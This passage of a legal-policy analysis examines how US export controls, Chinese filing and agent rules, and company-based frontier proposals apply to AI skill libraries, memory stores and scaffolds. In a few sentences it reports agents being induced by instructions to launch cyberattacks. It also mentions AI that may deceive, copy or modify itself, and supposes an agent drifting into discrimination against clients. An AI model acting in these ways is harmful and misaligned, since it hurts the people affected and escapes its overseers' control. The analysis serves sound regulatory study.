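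It remains unsettled whether the department had the power to do this. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein considers the export regulations a plausible basis but notes that it is disputed whether remote access is an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the government's authority. The court may never decide that question because the department has lifted the restrictions.

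Congress could settle part of this question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in June 2026 and would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the export regulations. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. If the bill passed, BIS could in principle write rules for foreign use of an agent on an American server, even if the users never download its scaffold or skills.

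### Weights, prompts, skills and scaffolds compared

None of these rules mentions prompts, skills or scaffolds. The table applies the general definitions to them as of December 2026, assuming that a US company made each item and has not published it.

| Item | Listed control | End-use and end-user rules | Remote use without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | None since BIS removed 4E091 | Could apply | Not an export on the traditional view, but the June letter treated model access as one |
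| System prompt | None | Could apply if the prompt counts as software or technology | Probably not an export |
| Skill library | None for general skills | Could apply, most clearly to scripts | Probably not an export unless the agent hands over a skill's contents |
| Self-edited scaffold | None for a general agent | Could apply | Probably not an export |

A company that sends closed weights to a foreign customer exports them, although it usually needs no licence. A company that only lets a foreign customer send questions and receive answers, without getting the weights, isn't exporting on the traditional view. The withdrawal of the June letter leaves it unclear whether BIS still holds that view.

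A system prompt is the hardest to classify. It instructs a computer, but in ordinary language, and no court appears to have decided whether text that a language model can follow is a program. It might instead count as information needed to use the agent, which would make it technology. The classification matters little in most cases, because no listed control would apply either way.

A skill may be both software and technology. Its scripts are software, and its written instructions are technology only if they concern the development, production or use of some item. Most of the roughly two million skills in public collections are exempt from the regulations because they are published. That exemption does not cover Case A's private library, so giving a foreign customer a copy would be an export of at least the scripts.

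Remote use is harder to classify for skills than for weights. BIS's traditional view assumes that the user receives no code or controlled technology, but an agent can print a script from its library or explain a stored procedure step by step. A foreign user could receive the useful part of a skill this way without downloading a file and without anyone at the company deciding to send it.

A scaffold is software. If a company builds on an open-source framework such as LangGraph, the framework's code is published, but the changes the company's agent makes in private are not. If the agent runs on a customer's server in another country, it may write those changes there. The company exported the first version, but it is unclear whether the regulations would treat later versions as American software or as foreign software with American parts, or whether the company would have to keep track of them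 at all.

For all four items, a company must also consider what it knows about the recipient. BIS published guidance on chips in May 2025, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explains that such guidance gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. BIS could issue similar guidance on skill libraries without creating a list entry. A separate rule bars US persons from knowingly supporting certain weapons programmes and foreign military-intelligence agencies without a licence. Because this rule covers services, it could apply to Case B's start-up even if no file left its servers.

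### Skills that contain controlled data

A skill can also fall under a control that has nothing to do with AI. If a skill contains the design of a missile component, the State Department's arms rules cover that design just as they would in a drawing or an email. The dual-use list has entries for technology used to make particular chemicals, materials and machines. It also covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which can defeat a computer's defences. A scaffold that had evolved to produce and launch attacks might fall under this entry, but a general coding agent that could be used for the same purpose probably would not.

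Whether export controls cover a file depends on what it contains, not on how useful it might be. A skill for running engineering simulations would help someone design a missile or a bicycle. Controls on technology generally cover only the information peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. They would normally cover a set of tested dimensions for a missile's guidance system, but not general advice on simulation.

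Shared libraries make this hard to manage. Suppose a defence contractor uses Case A's agent, which saves the tolerances for a controlled part as a tip for later jobs. Months later, the scaffold loads that tip for a manufacturer abroad. The company running the agent may have exported controlled data without a licence, and civil penalties under export law generally don't require intent. Keeping such a customer's store separate would be safer, though other customers would lose harmless lessons from the same work.

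### Whether controls on stores would make sense

The best argument for controlling stores is that they can transfer know-how to a model the United States doesn't control. Several experiments have shown that a store built with one model can improve another. An American company could therefore keep its weights in the United States while its skill library made a foreign open-weight model better at finding software flaws. Export law has long controlled know-how separately from machines, since someone with the right procedure can often build or buy the equipment.

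Export law also fits static files better than live models. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that export law's frameworks were "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and poorly fit systems that generate endless new output. Their objection is much weaker for a skill library that one company sells to another, because the library is a known set of files with a known buyer, and an official can read it.

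Controls on skills would be much harder to enforce than controls on weights. At two bytes per parameter, Case A's 300 billion active parameters alone take up 600 gigabytes. A library of a thousand skills at 20 kilobytes each takes up 20 megabytes, about 1/30,000 as much, and fits in an email attachment. Buyers can also recreate some skills by watching the agent work. If a company published its library, the exemption for published material would normally free it from control. Removing that exemption would invite a constitutional challenge. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, that the First Amendment protects source code, and instructions in plain English would have at least as strong a claim to protection.

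Controls could also hurt American companies without depriving anyone else of the capability. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction on Anthropic was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. A restriction on general skills would be even harder to sustain, because a foreign company can write its own in a few days. In a comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Cato Institute argued that developers can collect global usage data only if their models spread around the world. A library like Case A's grows out of such use, so excluding foreign customers would slow its growth.

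These objections are weaker for the few stores that are private, hard to recreate and useful for something dangerous. A library of tested methods for breaking into industrial control systems would be one example. BIS could list such stores in 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. Mayer Brown suggests using this category for AI models once officials have identified the relevant technical parameters. File size and training compute would not work as parameters for skills, so BIS would have to describe the contents, as it does for intrusion software, or test how much a store improves a model at a dangerous task.

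Even a well-drafted entry would apply to the store only as it was on the day of export. The November chip rule deals with later changes by requiring a licence if a data centre abroad starts giving Chinese companies significant computing power after the chips arrive. A similar rule could require a licence when an exported agent's store acquires a controlled ability. But the exporter could comply only if it could still see what the agent was saving, and a foreign customer running the agent on its own servers would have little reason to allow that.

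## China's regulation of AI services

China's rules on generative AI apply to the services a company offers to the public, regardless of how much computation went into the model, so they can bind a company that has never trained one. Customers can benefit from a skill library through such a service without receiving a copy of the library. Regulating the service should therefore make external stores easier to cover than they are under laws about models, but in practice coverage depends on what a provider has to do when its service changes after launch.

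### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has been writing rules for AI services with other ministries since 2022. It began with the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (English text from China Law Translate, 2022), which cover the algorithms that choose what people see online. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists five kinds of algorithm that the provisions cover: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, search and filter it, or make dispatching decisions. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file the algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment.

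Later rules use the same condition. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* lists services that meet it, including forums, blogs, chat rooms and short videos, and notes that an existing service also meets it if it adds one of these functions. A catch-all category covers other services that let the public express views or could move people to act, and most public chatbots can be classified under it.

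Rules on "deep synthesis", the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (translated by China Law Translate), followed in January 2023. Deep synthesis means using AI to generate or alter text, speech, images, video or virtual scenes, so it includes chatbots as well as deepfakes. The provisions also bind "technical supporters", the companies that supply technology to a service. Article 19 extends the filing procedure to them, including the duty to report changes (translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law).

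A third set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (text from China Law Translate), has applied since August 2023 to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company counts as a provider even if it offers the technology only through a programming interface. The provider is responsible for the content its service generates, so it is still responsible if a note in its memory store leads to an illegal answer. Services that can influence public opinion again need a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

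The details of the assessment are in a national standard on basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document by TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards.

### Filing and registration

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

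1. It applies to the CAC's office in its home province.
2. It assesses the service, or hires another organisation to do so. Under the 2024 requirements, people check at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable. The service then answers at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.
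3. It submits the assessment with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. The provincial office examines the documents and tries out the service, and the national CAC then conducts its own review.
5. The CAC publishes the name of the service and the company behind it, and the company displays its filing number to users.

The algorithm filing is a separate, lighter procedure. The company files online within ten working days of starting the service, stating the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and the results of a self-assessment.

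An application that only calls a model that has already been filed follows a shorter route, called registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, explains that local offices register applications that directly call such a model through an interface or by other means. The application must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page.

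By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 applications or functions. In September and October they added 133 filings and 224 registrations, so companies that build on other companies' models are now joining the system faster than those that file their own. One existing filing was also changed in those two months, but the notice doesn't include a reason.

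About 1,112 services already had a filing at the end of August. At a rate of one filing change every two months, the average service would update its filing about once every 185 years. Companies surely added memory, tools or new model versions to far more than one of these services in those two months. Either they report such changes in some other way, or they rarely treat them as changes to the filing.

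### When a service gains memory or skills

No provision lists memory or skills as a reason to file again, and the CAC does not appear to have published guidance on this, so providers have to rely on several general rules.

Under Article 24 of the algorithm provisions, a provider must update its filing within ten working days if the filed information changes. A company might file its chatbot as a service that answers questions, then turn it into an agent that remembers each customer and uses tools. The company should probably report this, because the form of the service has changed and the self-assessment no longer describes the product. But the agent could later save another hundred skills without changing any of the filed details.

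One could argue that a memory store adds an algorithm covered by the 2022 provisions, because the software that searches the store and selects entries resembles the search and filtering algorithms they cover. 解 and colleagues describe the provisions as covering algorithms that push information to users. A memory search passes its results to the model, so the argument is stronger for an assistant that also shows those results to its users.

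Article 20 of the deep synthesis provisions requires a security assessment when a provider launches a new product, application or function that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A tool that posts to social media for its users would meet this condition. A skill for filling in customs forms or for finding software flaws would not, although the second could do much more damage. Similarly, the 2018 general rules on security assessments require a new assessment when new technology greatly changes how a service works, but only if this greatly changes the service's influence on public opinion.

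TC260's 2024 requirements call for a provider to repeat its own assessment after important model updates or upgrades. As in the American laws, the scope of this clause depends largely on whether "model" includes the software around it. The document's security measures concern the whole service, which favours a broad reading. But the clause refers to the model, so a provider that has changed only its skill library could reasonably conclude that it has not updated the model.

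### Case B in China

Suppose Case B's start-up offers its memory and skill service to small traders in China as an assistant that anyone can sign up for. If the service could influence public opinion, the start-up must register it with the local office and display the name of the model it calls. Unlike the American state laws, these rules apply even though the start-up has not trained a model.

The start-up's model may prevent it from registering, because registration is open to applications that call a model with a Chinese filing, and an American developer may not have one. The start-up could switch to a Chinese model and keep its library. Its product page would then have to show the new model's name and number, even though most of what the assistant had learned would be unchanged. The page would not change if the start-up kept its current model and doubled its library.

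Whether a service needs a full filing or only registration also depends on whether the provider changes the model's weights. If the start-up fine-tuned the model on its customers' jobs, it would normally need a full filing, with checks on its training data, because it would no longer be simply calling a filed model. If it turned the same jobs into skills instead, registration could still be enough, even if the skills improved the assistant more than fine-tuning would have.

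The start-up might sell its service only to other companies. If a customer built the service into a public chatbot, the customer would be the provider, and the start-up might have to file as a technical supporter. The provisions loosely define a technical supporter as one that gives technical support to a deep synthesis service, which could easily describe a company that supplies a chatbot with memories. If the customer used the service only for its own staff, the 2023 measures would not apply.

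### Services that imitate people

China's most specific rules on changes to a service apply to AI companions. Five government bodies issued measures on "human-like interaction services" in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and research tools that don't involve such interaction, so they cover neither Case A's customs agent nor the traders' assistant.

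Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send a report to the provincial office when it launches a service or adds related functions. The same applies when new technology causes a major change in the service, when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when there is a risk to national security or the public interest. Giving a companion a lasting memory of its user would surely count as adding a related function, since emotional interaction can hardly continue without that memory. The company would then need a new assessment even if the model's weights were unchanged.

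Under Article 23, the assessment covers the handling of training data, responses to users in crisis, the number and ages of users, hours of use, protection of children and older people, and complaints. It covers little of what the companion can do. Memory, tools and skills are not on the list, though a final item allows for other important matters. The provider must monitor safety throughout the life of the service, including upgrades. The provincial office reviews the reports every year and can order a new assessment if the provider has not done one properly.

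Article 16 comes closer to regulating the memory store itself. Users must be able to copy and delete their past interaction data, such as chat records. The provider may not pass this data to third parties without the user's explicit consent, unless a law provides otherwise. A companion app that used Case B's service would therefore probably need each user's consent before it sent conversations to the start-up. Training a model on sensitive personal information requires separate consent, but the article does not extend that rule to a scaffold that pastes that information into the model's input. The article also leaves open whether deleting a chat must remove a skill the agent derived from it.

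Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the highest fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for cases in which someone's life or health was harmed. That is small for a large company, but regulators can also order the company to stop the service.

Several companies withdrew agents that users had built before anyone could order them to. 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长*, report that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut theirs down on the day the measures took effect, and that Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told them that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction. Doubao cited a "product adjustment". According to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen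 to shut down personalized AI agents*, Doubao let users export their agents' settings and conversation history, and planned to delete the data on 15 October. Users could therefore lose an agent while the model behind it remained available, and could try to rebuild the agent elsewhere from the exported files.

Legal Daily's column on the measures, *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), argues for regulating what builds up over time, because each message can comply with the rules while the messages together manipulate a user's emotions. Regulators therefore have to examine the product's design and purpose as well as its output. The same reasoning would apply to a skill library whose files are each harmless but together let an agent carry out an attack, though China has so far applied it only to emotional harm.

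Other scholars find the measures too vague about who is responsible. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose a risk test before launch and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would help with a service like Case B's, because the companion app, the memory company and the model's developer each control a different part of the product.

### New rules for agents

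In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links to the government's "AI plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy. Huanqiu's *经济热点快评\|为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* quotes the definition of an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, which makes memory part of what defines an agent. Huanqiu also gives a reason for the guidelines that is unrelated to content, which is that OpenClaw and similar agents had proved they could be induced by instructions to launch cyberattacks. But the guidelines set directions for policy and industry, and do not replace the filing rules with a test of what an agent can do.

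Seven national standards followed in June. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that they set out how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call external tools. The standards are meant to make products work together, but common identifiers could also help an investigator trace which agent used which tool.

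On 6 November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents, which goes further in regulating changes after release. According to *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026), a company that upgrades such agents over the air must first draw up a plan, have experts evaluate it and seek comments. China already supervises software updates to cars in a similar way. The notice also calls for risk assessments and tighter management of agents' permissions and the tasks they carry out. A phone maker that sent every customer a new skill library as an online upgrade would probably have to follow the upgrade process.

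The notice is less likely to cover what the agent learns on the phone. People's Daily Online's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) describes these agents as able to learn and call other apps. An agent that saves a new routine after booking a flight changes without the manufacturer sending out an upgrade.

The table compares two changes under each rule: the company launches a memory or skill feature, or the agent fills its store through use.

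| Rule | Company launches the feature | Agent fills the store |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions, Article 24 | Update the filing if filed details change | Probably nothing |
| Deep synthesis provisions, Article 20 | New assessment if the feature can influence public opinion | Nothing |
| TC260 requirements of 2024 | New assessment if this is an important model update | Probably nothing |
| Human-like interaction measures, Article 22 | New assessment, for companion services | New assessment only if another condition applies, such as a safety risk |
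| Notice on devices with agents | Plan, expert evaluation and comments, for an online upgrade | Probably nothing |

In July the CAC published draft general measures on internet information services, which may lead to a broader revision. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) quotes Wang Limei, a law professor, as saying that such services now include agents. The draft would still require security assessments from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and would give this existing condition a firmer legal basis.

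### Private use and dangerous abilities

The largest gap is that the 2023 measures exempt research and development, and companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could build a skill library for breaking into industrial control systems and use it only internally, without having to file anything under the measures. The American state laws at least require large frontier developers to consider the risks of using their own models internally. Latham & Watkins mention a partial remedy in China, rules from March 2026 that require organisations to review AI activities that pose ethical risks. The rules require expert review only for certain high-risk activities, such as those affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health.

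For services that do file, the tests mostly concern what the service says. TC260's requirements list 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. A tester asks a question and judges the answer. This can detect a memory store containing banned material, provided that the tester uses the store. It can't show whether an agent with a thousand skills could get through a hospital's defences over several hours, because the standard test includes no such task. Enforcement has also concentrated elsewhere. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher approach to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

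In the 2024 requirements, the authorities also tell providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold modifies itself in the ordinary sense, but the requirements include no test or pass mark for any of these abilities. In September 2026 the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes as a set of principles. The CAC could apply such principles to external stores by adding tests of dangerous abilities to the assessment it already requires, and having providers run them with memory, tools and skills switched on. It has an advantage over the American states because it already has a register that includes companies like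 Case B's and can order them to carry out an assessment.

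## Regulating the developer as a company

China's filing rules can bind Case B's start-up because they apply to whoever offers the service. In the United States, a leading alternative to regulating models is to regulate the companies that develop them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying frontier rules to a company based on its own characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. The rules would then cover the company's risky activities as a whole, whichever of its models is involved.

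Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. He has since announced, on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI", that he will build a policy team at OpenAI, one of the companies such rules would cover.

### Why companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the abilities and risks of powerful AI systems come partly from the scaffold and from inference compute, since these systems often combine several models with other software. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that does better the longer it reasons. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

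Counting training compute would become even harder if models kept learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that including all the compute used to run a model would put so many models over the threshold that it would no longer distinguish the capable ones. A law could instead consider how densely an activity updates the weights, but they expect the line between training and use to be hard to draw. Compute spent filling a skill library would not count under that approach, because it updates no weights.

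Models that help create other models raise a similar puzzle. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Should the law cover the new model because of where its design came from? The same question arises if a smaller model uses a skill library written by a frontier model. If the law applies based on the company rather than the model, the answer doesn't affect whether the law applies.

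A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid these puzzles, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Under a spending trigger, a company can test what its skill library has added without risk that the result will bring it under the law.

The proposal to regulate the developer as a company takes financial regulation as its precedent. American drug law mainly regulates individual products, which works because a drug already on the market rarely becomes riskier through something its maker does later. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so many of the rules apply to the bank as a firm. An agent with a shared store resembles the bank's service, since one bad file can change what the agent does for every customer. But the precedent doesn't fully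 support covering only companies that spend above a threshold. Even a small bank needs a charter, and its size only determines which further duties it has. A law could similarly cover every company that runs shared skill libraries and reserve the heavier duties for the large ones.

### The sample text applied to both companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer statutory language that they describe as illustrative. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or organisation that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Covered research and development means activity "intended to develop or train one or more advanced artificial intelligence models" on large and varied datasets. The models must be intended to handle a wide range of tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable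 to a typical person's. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider a threshold based on computing costs alone, or a test that combines the two measures.

Case A's company does this kind of research, so whether the law covers it depends only on how much it spends. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, its largest training run cost about $25 million, a fortieth of the threshold. Salaries, experiments and failed runs would also count, but the company might still fall short. Its spending on the scaffold and skill library probably wouldn't count, because that work doesn't train a model on a dataset. Even if it did count, the computing needed to write the library would add only about $4,000.

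The library therefore has almost no effect on whether the law applies, but if the law does apply, the company's duties can cover the library along with its agents, memory products and internal tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle what those duties should be, and they could range from simple disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants. They suggest, among other things, that a company regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has discovered in its models or systems, and the tests it used to look for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability, including a decision to build an existing model into a new system.

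A company that launched a persistent memory feature would then not need to decide whether it had "substantially modified" a model. Regular reports would also suit a library that grows one file at a time, because they don't depend on a launch. The word "discovered" is a weakness, because a company that never repeated its tests with the library attached could truthfully report that it had discovered nothing, although it would have to reveal how little it had tested. A regulator could address this by requiring new tests for each report.

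The sample text would not cover Case B's start-up at any size. Even if the start-up spent $5 billion a year on its library, none of that money would go towards training a model. A legislature could cover the start-up by also counting spending on agents, memory products and skills, but the law would still not apply until that spending passed the threshold.

There is some support for giving such companies duties. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and GovAI, discuss "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better base model. If a third-party company's agent is significantly more capable than the model it runs on, they consider that company best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risks. They admit that it would be difficult to find the few relevant companies among many providers.

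### Company tests in laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois already combine a model test with a company test. A company that has trained a frontier model has additional duties if its revenue is above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a broader combination, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. The state laws are narrower, since most of their duties concern frontier models. The broader combination would also cover a frontier developer's smaller models and any skill libraries sold with them, but it would still not cover Case A's company.

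Congress has also considered tests that apply to the company. The draft Great American AI Act added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, developed from the same framework, followed in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It defines a large frontier developer as one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment and give it access to unredacted records at any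 time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

The bill counts spending on developing, modifying, securing and evaluating AI as well as training it, so work on agents and skills probably counts. But the spending test applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the companies in Case A and Case B could each spend $20 billion without coming under the bill.

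For the companies it does cover, the bill treats memory more clearly than the state laws do. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a frontier model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, and gives "adding a new feature" as an example. Adding persistent memory easily fits this definition if it adds enough risk. Gradual growth of the stored memory fits less well, because the company keeps deploying the model in the same way. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

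The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It would preserve state rules on companies that deploy AI, so a state might still be able to regulate the start-up in Case B. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pushing for a committee session in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

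The bill closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea is the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025). Its thresholds are in dollars rather than computing operations. It covers a developer that has made at least one foundation model with $5 million of computing, and whose foundation models from the past 12 months used at least $100 million of computing in total. The bill values computing at market cloud prices, so a company with its own chips couldn't claim a lower cost. According to LegiPlex, a committee approved the bill in September 2025, and the House referred it again a week later.

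At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 operations, so the company would have to train about four models like Case A's within a year before the law applied. If computing became half as expensive, it would have to train about eight.

A covered developer would have to publish a report at least every 90 days. When the level of a risk had changed, the report would assess whichever of the developer's models was most dangerous in that respect, whether or not the developer had released it. The developer would also have to explain how it decides whether to run further assessments when it "combines the foundation models with other software". This includes adding a skill library, but the developer would still write its own test for when a new assessment is needed.

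| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for extra duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Not covered | Not covered |
| Michigan bill | One model with $5 million of computing | $100 million of computing for models in 12 months | Covered if it trains about four such models a year | Not covered |
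| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year on developing models | Covered if it spends enough | Not covered |
| A test that also counts spending on agents and stores | None | A figure chosen by the legislature | Covered if it spends enough | Covered once it is large |

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that such differences between states will make compliance harder as more of them pass laws. A company test doesn't solve this problem unless the states agree on what spending to count.

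### Small firms, large firms and the choice of a figure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that thresholds based on a company's properties could miss important developers, because small organisations can build influential and risky models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. External stores strengthen this objection. A useful library can cost a few thousand dollars to write, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it. The CyberEvolver hacking agent needed only open-weight models.

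Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had them, a second set of company rules might work. Otherwise they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They argue that the leading developers would still need rules, because some risks will be new or greater at the frontier. This is a good reason to regulate those developers, but it doesn't address the risk from a small company with a dangerous library.

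The working group also worried that a company test could cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text largely avoids this by counting research spending instead of total revenue. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales would not qualify unless it spent heavily on developing general models. However, this narrow definition also excludes Case B's start-up. If a legislature instead counted all spending on agents and memory, a bank that spent $1 billion on assistants for its own staff might qualify. The legislature could avoid that by counting such spending only when a company supplies the product to others.

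Any spending threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Nobody has shown that a company becomes dangerous when it spends $1 billion, or that a model does at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a spending threshold would need fewer updates, since the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. That works for identifying the leaders, but a threshold meant to cover every dangerous company would have to fall over time, as a compute threshold with that aim would. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds, so lowering them would take a new statute.

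A company might also try to split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in corporate, labour and banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' spending together, regardless of how a company accounts for it. Neither approach would combine Case B's start-up with the developer of its model, because they are independent companies.

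Rules for companies may produce little more than paperwork, even if the trigger is well chosen. Goemans and colleagues warn that compliance can become a formality, and that licensing could protect established firms from competitors. In a later essay, Ball proposed that certified independent auditors examine the laboratories. SmarterX, an AI education company, replies that the people qualified to do this are the same people the laboratories pay enormous sums to build models.

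### Changes after release

The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises an objection that is directly relevant to stores. The companies that best understand frontier models now also determine what those models can do. If a model kept learning as people used it, users would gain some of that control, but they know far less about how to test the model. Rules on how a company behaves during development would then have less effect on what the model can eventually do.

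In his example, a developer trains its model not to discriminate. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and may have been unable to detect it. The developer has the expertise but didn't make the change.

Wilf-Townsend writes about models whose weights change through use. He describes existing memory features as attempts to manage the lack of continual learning, and suggests that if continual learning is only better memory, it may not raise major regulatory concerns. In SkillsBench, a flood-forecasting skill produced a large gain without changing the weights, which gives reason to doubt this. His insurance example could also happen without training if the agent saved notes on past decisions and used them to judge the next client.

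How far his objection applies to a store depends on who controls the store. In Case A, the lessons come from customers' jobs, but the company runs the agent and keeps the library. It can read new skills, test the agent with them and delete the ones that cause trouble. This is much easier than finding and removing one lesson from a set of weights. The company's conduct after release therefore matters as much as its conduct during training, and rules that regulate the company can cover both. Ball and Ramakrishnan have this in mind when they call for continuous monitoring of widely used systems.

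The objection is stronger when a customer keeps the store on its own servers. The developer may have sold thousands of agents that were identical at first but now have different abilities, and it can't inspect any of them. Requiring the developer to monitor every customer's store would raise the privacy concerns that Wilf-Townsend mentions. He also suggests regulating how developers allow their models to change. For example, a law could require developers to ship agents that can't save executable code to the store without a person's approval, though a customer with full control of the software could remove that limit.

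In Case B, control has passed to another company, not to ordinary users. The start-up can test its own library, so it has much of the knowledge that Wilf-Townsend fears users will lack. Duties on the model's developer would be poorly targeted here for the reason he gives, but the same duties could work well if they applied to the start-up.

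## Regulating AI systems and agents

Several proposals regulate the deployed system or the agent, regardless of who trained the model. They could therefore apply to the start-up in Case B, which runs a system but trains no model. However, an agent that saves new skills every day soon differs from the one that was tested or registered, so the rules need a way to decide when it has become a new agent.

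### What counts as an agent

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that EU legislators deliberately left the term undefined and regulated AI systems in general, so that they would not have to update a definition whenever the technology changed.

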